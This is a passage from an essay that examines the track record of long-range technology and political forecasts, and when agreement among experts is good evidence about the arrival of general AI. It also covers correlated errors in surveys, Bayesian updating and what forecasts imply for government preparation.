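*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) directly compares expert judgment with extrapolation for six energy technologies. It checks forecasts made in various earlier years against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, and others came from simple models based on Moore's law or Wright's law. Moore's law here means that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If that percentage is 20, five doublings cut the cost to about a third of its starting level.

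The models' central estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies and market forces changed the energy sector in ways that earlier data did not reflect.

Experts also gave narrower ranges than the models when forecasting costs for 2030. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews found many experts seriously overconfident, with actual values too often falling outside their ranges.

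These results support extrapolation over intuition when a good series of measurements exists. They are less helpful for predicting when a new kind of machine will appear, since solar forecasters only have to estimate the price of a panel that people can already buy.

### Political forecasts after 25 years

Most old technology forecasts came without probabilities, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts with probabilities in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 the outcomes of the 25-year forecasts were known. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasters did. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group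 also forecast changes to national borders.

Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than other well-educated forecasters. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.034 across the three periods, compared with 0.057 for the others. Both averages are low partly because few countries acquired the weapons. But the specialists still clearly beat the score of about 0.12 that someone would have got on the 25-year questions by answering zero every time.

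On questions about borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Errors on those questions also grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how well the forecasters told likely cases from unlikely ones. If one country became a nuclear power within 25 years and another didn't, the specialists rated the first as more likely to do so about 97 percent of the time, and the generalists about 89 percent.

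Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest that people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have known warning signs. For example, North Korea and Pakistan, two of the countries that went on to test nuclear weapons, already had programs to develop them. The samples were also small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country.

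The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, a question that has more in common with general AI. The specialists gave an 11 percent chance that at least one nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18 percent. None was used, so the specialists scored better, but a single attack would have reversed the ranking.

Tetlock and colleagues warn that experts who dismiss a risk more firmly than other people do will look more accurate until the event happens. Each year without general AI similarly improves the record of people who called it unlikely, whether or not they had good reasons.

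### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser later tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, to help the grantmaker Open Philanthropy decide how much to rely on its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that he could learn little from past forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) explains why.

Many predictions are too vague to check. One, made in 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beat people at chess but could do nothing else would count. If it would, the prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, but if "high-IQ" meant general intelligence, the prediction was wrong.

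Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so we can't check their calibration. And without a simple forecasting method to compare them with, we can't tell a skilled forecaster from one who picked easy questions.

Precise forecasts can also be scored wrongly. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, which included a 1978 forecast that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The forecast was close, as the true figure was 58.5 percent. But the follow-up treated it as a prediction of when the figure would first reach about 55 percent, which happened in 1985. That was five years early, and the 30 percent margin allowed only 3.6 years on a 12-year forecast, so the follow-up counted it as a failure.

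Selective examples also make the record of long-range forecasts hard to judge. Muehlhauser found that people who believe in long-range forecasting usually cite a few predictions that look prescient, while skeptics cite a few famous failures. Either list would look much the same whether forecasters were usually right or usually wrong.

### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this by choosing people who were not famous for their forecasts. He asked the research company Arb to find predictions in the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The table shows how many of their predictions 30 or more years ahead were right, leaving out ambiguous cases:

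| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult ones | Difficult, about technology and dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44 percent) | 11 of 15 | 10 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47 percent) | 85 of 167 | 14 of 24 | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32 percent) | 14 of 34 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 1 |

Together the three were right 44 percent of the time, or 37 percent if the 69 ambiguous predictions count as wrong. Karnofsky calls the record fine because many of the successes were not obvious in advance. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But Karnofsky admits he has no clear benchmark for a good score. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

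Dan Luu, a software engineer, examined people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their predictions much more harshly. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10 percent. Many of the others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. According to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu sees this record as evidence against current attempts to predict the distant future.

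The two were judging different people, but Kurzweil's case shows how much the scoring also matters. Luu scored him as 7 percent accurate on a list of predictions that an admirer had cited as 86 percent accurate. Karnofsky mentions two other assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They found that his predictions about 2009 were true about as often as false, while his false predictions about 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

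Karnofsky argues that even a 50 percent success rate would be enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. That is reasonable only if such forecasts resemble Asimov's rather than Kurzweil's, and we can't determine from either collection which they resemble.

Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than his percentages. He found that poor forecasters applied one big idea, often exponential growth, to every subject, while better ones knew their subject in detail. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, it was rising by only about 0.2 years a year in the US and 0.3 worldwide, mostly because fewer people were dying young.

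This fits Albright's finding. People who followed measured trends in computing did well, but Kurzweil exaggerated a trend and then assumed it would accelerate.

### Flight, atomic power and fusion

Yudkowsky used the first two of these cases to argue that experts can fail to see that a breakthrough is close. In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903.

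Wright's pessimism followed a summer in which the brothers' new glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published data. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of different wing shapes and found that the figures they had relied on were wrong. Flight had seemed half a century away partly because of an error that they could correct within months.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the prospect of atomic energy as "moonshine" at a scientific meeting in Leicester on September 11, 1933. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms and, on average, got back less energy than they put in.

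Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next day. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of a way around the problem. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike other atoms and release four, and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 but did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

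Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he should not have generalized from it. Today's critics of large language models could make the same mistake. But turning Szilard's idea into a working reactor took nine more years and a wartime program.

Forecasters made the opposite error with fusion power, expecting it too soon. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

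The expected date for fusion power has kept slipping. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, a large experimental fusion reactor in France, they expected to start it in 2016. In 2024 the project proposed to begin research operations in 2034, again ten years away. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to the public. Some forecasters did foresee slow progress, and the collection Muehlhauser commissioned includes a correct prediction that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

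These cases show that leading experts can be wrong by decades in either direction, even about their own work, but not how often. If a scientist had said in 1901 that nobody would reach the Moon within fifty years, she would have been right, and hardly anyone would quote her now. Measuring how often experts are wrong would require collecting every such statement from a given period before knowing which were wrong, and none of the studies above did that.

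### How far general AI resembles these cases

General AI belongs to computing, the field where long-range forecasts have done best. Developers have also measured AI's inputs and some of its abilities for years. But there is no agreed test for general AI, whereas the successful forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list described easily recognized uses of technology, such as satellite television.

General AI resembles flight and fusion in having a natural example. Birds showed that flight was possible, the Sun shows that fusion is, and the human brain shows that general intelligence is. Such examples are a good reason to reject "never", but they are little help in predicting the date. Knowing that birds fly did not help Wright estimate when people would, and knowing that the Sun runs on fusion has not helped anyone predict when a fusion plant will open.

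AI developers can learn from their mistakes much faster than fusion researchers can. A large fusion reactor takes decades to build and earns nothing from customers until it works, while AI companies release several models a year and sell imperfect ones to pay for the next. They are more like the Wright brothers, who could test wing designs quickly in a wind tunnel. This is a reason to doubt that the expected date for general AI will keep being pushed back as fusion's has, unless general AI requires a new idea that faster experiments wouldn't help anyone find.

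The energy forecasts went wrong partly because governments and markets changed how quickly people adopted the technology. Similar changes could affect AI, since investment could keep growing or governments could decide to slow development.

AI's growing role in its own development has no close parallel in these cases. Cheaper solar panels attract more buyers, which lowers costs further, but the panels don't help researchers design better ones. If AI takes over much of the research, the pace of earlier technologies will be a poor guide to how quickly the remaining problems can be solved.

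## When agreement among experts is evidence

The record of past forecasts doesn't settle how much weight experts deserve on general AI. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed conditions under which experience makes people good judges, and under which agreement among them is a sign of knowledge. Forecasts of general AI meet few of these conditions. Even if experts agreed on a date, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement about the cause of a disease.

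### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of experts, while Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were often right. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them.

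Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. But sick babies show early signs, and the nurses had seen many such babies and found out afterwards what was wrong with them. People learn little from practice if they don't find out the results. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that expertise requires "immediate, accurate feedback", which experience can provide only if the task is predictable.

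In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about expertise because they had studied different fields. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts showed genuine skill, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. People did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they were judging did not keep changing.

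By these standards, forecasting general AI is about as unfavorable a task as one could design:

| Forecast | When forecasters learn the result | Chances to practice | How steady the process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature | The next day | Every day | Very steady, with long records |
| AI's best score on a test next year | Within a year | Several tests a year | Clear trends with sudden jumps |
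| The arrival of general AI | Perhaps decades later | None | Unknown, since the methods may change |

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart et al., 1997) found that weather forecasters agreed closely about temperature and precipitation and were also highly accurate. Their agreement is strong evidence because they find out every day how far off they were. They do less well with hail. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise." An AI researcher may be very good at predicting whether next week's experiment will work and no better than anyone else at predicting when general AI will arrive.

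Confidence is a poor guide to which kind of judgment we are hearing. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of them. He and Klein add that people are often too confident when their evidence is flimsy but consistent, such as several stories that all illustrate the same point.

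Nuclear specialists in Philip Tetlock's later data made useful forecasts 25 years ahead, so Kahneman and Klein went too far when they called long-range political forecasting "simply impossible". They relied on his early research, in which experienced specialists did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. But the nuclear specialists could see cues in existing weapons programs, and nobody knows what the equivalent cues for general AI are.

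The two conditions also apply more to intuition than to calculation. A forecaster needs little intuition to extend METR's time horizons to next year, but she does need it to decide how long a time horizon would amount to general AI, and nobody has had any practice at that.

### What outsiders can check

An official usually can't judge the technical arguments herself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists other evidence she can use: how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree, what credentials they have, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

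Most of the usual ways to judge experts are less helpful for general AI. A skilled debater can seem better informed than she is. Credentials show that someone can do AI research, but not that they know when others will finish it. Experts' interests are easier to discover and can matter a great deal. In one comparison of reports on new cancer drugs, 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. But people on both sides of the dispute over general AI have money at stake.

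Goldman thinks experts' past record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Ordinary people can't check an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in the right place that day can see whether it was correct. Astronomers have earned our trust about the next eclipse by correctly predicting earlier ones. Nobody has a record like that on general AI. The closest is a record of predicting AI test scores, and people who expected very different dates for general AI predicted those scores about equally well.

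### Shared knowledge and mere agreement

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that an outsider can infer that a claim is true from researchers' agreement only if knowledge explains that agreement better than luck, a shared bias or a decision to present a united front. Leading American geneticists presented such a front in 1956, when they issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and that the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

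Miller proposes three conditions for treating agreement among experts as evidence. The researchers must mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion, and the people who agree must be socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree, and a few dissenters don't destroy a consensus. His example is that almost all scientists accept that HIV causes AIDS, and doctors base treatment and prevention on it.

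Surveys of AI researchers do badly on the requirement that respondents mean the same thing. Miller discusses the view that a poll is a typical case of accidental agreement, because respondents answer for their own reasons and may understand the question differently. AI Impacts reduces this problem by defining its terms and testing its questions on people who think aloud as they answer. But researchers still give dates more than half a century apart for when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation, so the problem remains.

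Trends in test scores suggest that general AI could arrive within years, but success rates on real research tasks suggest that it is further away. An expert can reach almost any date depending on how much weight they give each.

To illustrate the need for diversity, Miller imagines that several kinds of study all find that secondhand smoke doesn't cause lung cancer, and that we then learn tobacco companies helped pay for every one of them. Knowledge would no longer be the best explanation for the studies' agreement. AI Impacts invites a broad range of researchers, but it probably hears from too few at the leading companies, and women made up only about a tenth of those it invited in 2023. It is easier to see how the shortage of company researchers could affect a forecast date than how the shortage of women could.

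Diverse experts can still agree on something false, because they can make the same mistake for different reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies earned more from antacids, which patients took for years, than they could from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 the scientist Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics to show that the consensus was wrong.

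Experts could agree that general AI is decades away without copying one another. An academic might say so because she fears ridicule, an engineer because his own system keeps failing, and an official because she doesn't want to cause alarm.

Agreement about measured facts is much better evidence than agreement about forecasts, which nobody can check in advance. Researchers who expect general AI at very different times agree that language models have become far better at mathematics. People with different interests have run the tests and checked the proofs, and any of them could have exposed a mistake. Marcus, who has argued for years that these models are overrated, accepts that they have solved some open problems. When critics of a technology accept a result in its favor, an outsider can be fairly confident that the result is real.

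### Why thousands of forecasters may count as two

Counting how many people agree is misleading when they copy one another. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. As Miller explains, Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. If she repeats his opinion 80 percent of the time in either case, her agreement adds no evidence.

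In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle isn't always true. A follower who chose her guru carefully may be an exception, since her choice is some evidence that he is reliable. Miller adds that experts who discuss a question or divide up the work often reach a better answer than they would alone, although their opinions are no longer independent. The problem is errors that discussion doesn't correct because everyone shares them.

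The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. The correlation between two forecasters' errors, written *r*, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make exactly the same error. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | 25 forecasters are worth | 2,778 forecasters are worth |
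|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column uses the number of people who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey. At a correlation of 0.5, that many forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones, and hardly more than a group of 25 would.

Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, one shared by the whole field and one individual, and each part is typically about 10 years. The forecasters' errors are then correlated at 0.5, and a single forecaster is typically wrong by about 14 years. Averaging 2,778 answers reduces the individual part to about ten weeks, because forecasts that are too early offset those that are too late. The shared part remains, so the average is still typically wrong by about 10 years. Averaging just two forecasters would be as accurate if their errors were also typically 14 years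 but independent of each other.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. We don't know the real figure for general AI, because measuring it would take many forecasts with known outcomes. Wide disagreement among researchers doesn't show that the correlation is low, since their answers could still share a large error that we can't see. Even at 0.5, the average of a survey is considerably better than a single expert's opinion, but beyond a few dozen people, adding more of the same kind improves it very little.

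AI researchers have many opportunities to make the same error. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and see the same systems succeed or fail. They may also fall into the same habits of thought. Kahneman and Klein describe how people answer a hard question by unconsciously substituting an easier one. Yudkowsky suspected that a researcher who can't tell when general AI will arrive might instead report how difficult her work feels. Since most researchers find their work difficult, they would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

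Dates that people have already heard can have a similar effect. In one of Kahneman and Klein's examples, some people first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. The two groups' estimates can be expected to differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. A researcher who keeps reading that general AI is decades away, or that it will arrive in 2028, may base an estimate on that date without noticing.

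### Laboratories and universities

Shared errors may affect only part of a field. In interviews about AI that does AI research, Field and colleagues found that opinions often differed by type of employer. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to such systems through steady improvement, while academics more often thought major obstacles remained that would require new ideas. Participants also said their colleagues tended to agree with them.

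The participants' explanations are mostly social rather than technical. One academic called skepticism a cultural habit of universities, where people assume that anyone who doesn't criticize doesn't know enough. Another said that someone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the companies, managers encouraged such conversations. Participants also pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies have to impress investors while academics have to satisfy reviewers.

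These accounts give us reasons to discount both groups. But company researchers may also know more. One said people inside the companies had watched the systems improve and had seen that earlier objections "just turned out to be false". Company researchers can also use models that nobody outside has seen, and 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research to themselves. If that happens, academics' forecasts could become more out of date even if their judgment is as good as before.

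The study can't show how much of the divide comes from knowledge and how much from culture. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of them recruited through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Only seven worked at a leading AI company at the time; four others had worked at one before, and nine were academics. One researcher developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for some comparisons. Anthropic, Claude's developer, had staff among the participants.

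If the divide between academics and company researchers is real, agreement between the two groups would be stronger evidence than agreement within either one. Suppose forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between the groups. A large survey of academics would then provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasters. Adding another thousand academics would barely change that, but adding an equally large survey of company researchers would double it to about four.

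### How far the word "decades" should move us

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where people who trust the experts disagree with people who don't. Suppose an official thinks general AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, then learns that the experts say it is decades away. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance they would say this if it were that far off, and a 50 percent chance if it were near.

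In 100 imaginary cases like this, general AI is near in 20, and the experts say "decades" in 10 of those. It is far off in the other 80, and they say "decades" in 72 of those. She would therefore hear "decades" in 82 cases, and general AI would be near in 10 of them. Her estimate of the chance that it is near should fall from 20 percent to about 12 percent.

Her colleague also starts with a 20 percent chance that general AI is near, and agrees that experts would say "decades" 90 percent of the time if it were far off. But he trusts them to notice if it were near, and thinks they would then say "decades" only 10 percent of the time. In his 100 cases, he would hear "decades" 74 times, and general AI would be near in only 2 of those. His estimate falls to about 3 percent.

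People who trust the expert consensus and people who doubt it disagree about how likely experts would be to say "decades" even if general AI were near. If that probability were 90 percent, the experts' opinion would be almost no evidence that general AI is far off. Yudkowsky argues that the probability is high, because a distant technology and a near one feel much the same to researchers. People who trust the consensus rarely state a probability, but their position depends on it being low.

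The evidence suggests that the chance of experts calling a technology distant when it is actually close isn't very low. Leading experts failed to foresee powered flight and atomic energy, and AI forecasters have failed to predict several sudden improvements in test scores. A defender of the experts can reply that predicting success on a mathematics test three years too late is very different from predicting general AI twenty years too late. Studies of old forecasts can't determine how high the chance is, because none of them collected what experts had said before each major technology arrived.

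The result also depends on how many independent opinions the official thinks she has heard. Each of ten experts might say "decades" half the time even if general AI were near. If all ten said it independently, her estimate of the chance that general AI is near would fall below one in a thousand. If shared errors made the ten worth only two independent opinions, it would fall to about 7 percent. Treating a consensus as many separate pieces of evidence can therefore produce near certainty from opinions that are each weak evidence.

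The same reasoning applies if experts stop saying "decades". The official's figures imply that her estimate should then rise from 20 to about 56 percent, and her colleague's imply that his should rise to about 69 percent. Anyone who relied heavily on the consensus in 2016 has more reason than a skeptic to change their mind if it breaks down. For now the evidence is mixed. The latest AI Impacts date is 18 years after its survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still give 2050.

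### What a change of date means

AI researchers' combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in each AI Impacts survey since the first. Some people conclude that experts are biased toward late dates and that we should expect the date to move earlier again in the next survey.

A good forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as general AI by 2036, shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If she gives it 20 percent now but is sure she will say 30 percent next year, she already has a reason to say 30. News can change her estimate, but on average the changes should cancel out.

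Three moves in the same direction are still weak evidence of bias. If each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, all three would be earlier one time in eight. One of the three was only a year or two, which is practically no change. The other two came little more than a year apart and may both reflect the success of ChatGPT and the models that followed it, which would make them closer to one surprise than two.

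A median date differs from a probability for a fixed year because it should move later as time passes without general AI or any other news. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 40 years, so her median date is 20 years away. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, 30 years remain and her new median is 15 years ahead, or 25 years after she began. Her date has moved five years later, although she has made no mistake and learned nothing new about AI. A consistent forecast requires some slippage of this kind, though people sometimes mock forecasters whose dates keep slipping.

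The recent change in forecasts is larger than it looks. In 2016, researchers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2061. By the end of 2024, it had not arrived. Half of the remaining 90 percent is 45 percent, so their new median should have been the year in which the old forecast reached 55 percent (10 plus 45). Extending a straight line through the two old dates puts that at about 2065. The researchers surveyed that December said 2042. News about AI had therefore moved their date earlier by some 23 years, rather than the 19 years between the published dates.

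A large revision to a forecast shows that researchers respond to evidence, which is a reason to trust them more. It also shows that they knew little about what was coming when they gave the earlier date. An official who planned around 2061 would have lost almost two decades of expected preparation time in eight years.

### From dates to decisions

In 2016 the White House council argued that long-term concerns about general AI should have little effect on current policy. Even if the experts were probably right about the date, that conclusion also depends on how long preparation takes and how much warning the government will get.

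A government can safely wait for signs of general AI only if they appear early enough for it to finish preparing. If preparation takes ten years and the signs appear two years ahead, a government that waits for them will finish eight years after general AI arrives. Training independent evaluators, agreeing on international rules and building secure computing centers could all take years. A median forecast of when general AI will arrive doesn't show how long preparation will take or how early the signs will appear.

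The value of an early start also depends on the chance of an early arrival. Suppose an unprepared country would lose 100 units from an early arrival, and preparing now would prevent half of that loss. With a 12 percent chance of early arrival, preparation is worth up to 6 units. With a 3 percent chance, it is worth up to 1.5. A program that costs 4 units therefore makes sense to the official in the earlier example but not to her colleague, because they disagree about how often experts miss a nearby breakthrough.

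This calculation can justify too much, because a tiny chance of a large enough disaster would support almost any precaution, including ones that do serious damage themselves. A government that acts too early might delay useful medicines or software, write rules for a kind of system that nobody ends up building, or use up public patience before the danger is real.

Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed worried about this when they discussed "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One participant thought "Setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development", but that lines drawn too late would be useless. Another pointed out that a precise threshold, such as a test score, is easier to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. A third expected that any threshold chosen now would look silly in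 hindsight.

Participants were divided over red lines, but almost all supported measures to make AI development more transparent. For example, companies might have to report how much of their research AI is doing, or tell the government about powerful systems they use only internally. Such rules are much less burdensome than a ban, and a government can drop them if progress stalls. They also give the government more warning, so it has less need to base decisions on an uncertain date.

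Katja Grace suggests in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that researchers' rough estimates are often a better reason to study a problem urgently than to act on the exact numbers. The council recommended research and monitoring in 2016, and both are sensible responses to a small chance of general AI arriving early. But monitoring works only if outsiders can see what the leading companies have built, and if the government has prepared enough to act on what it sees.
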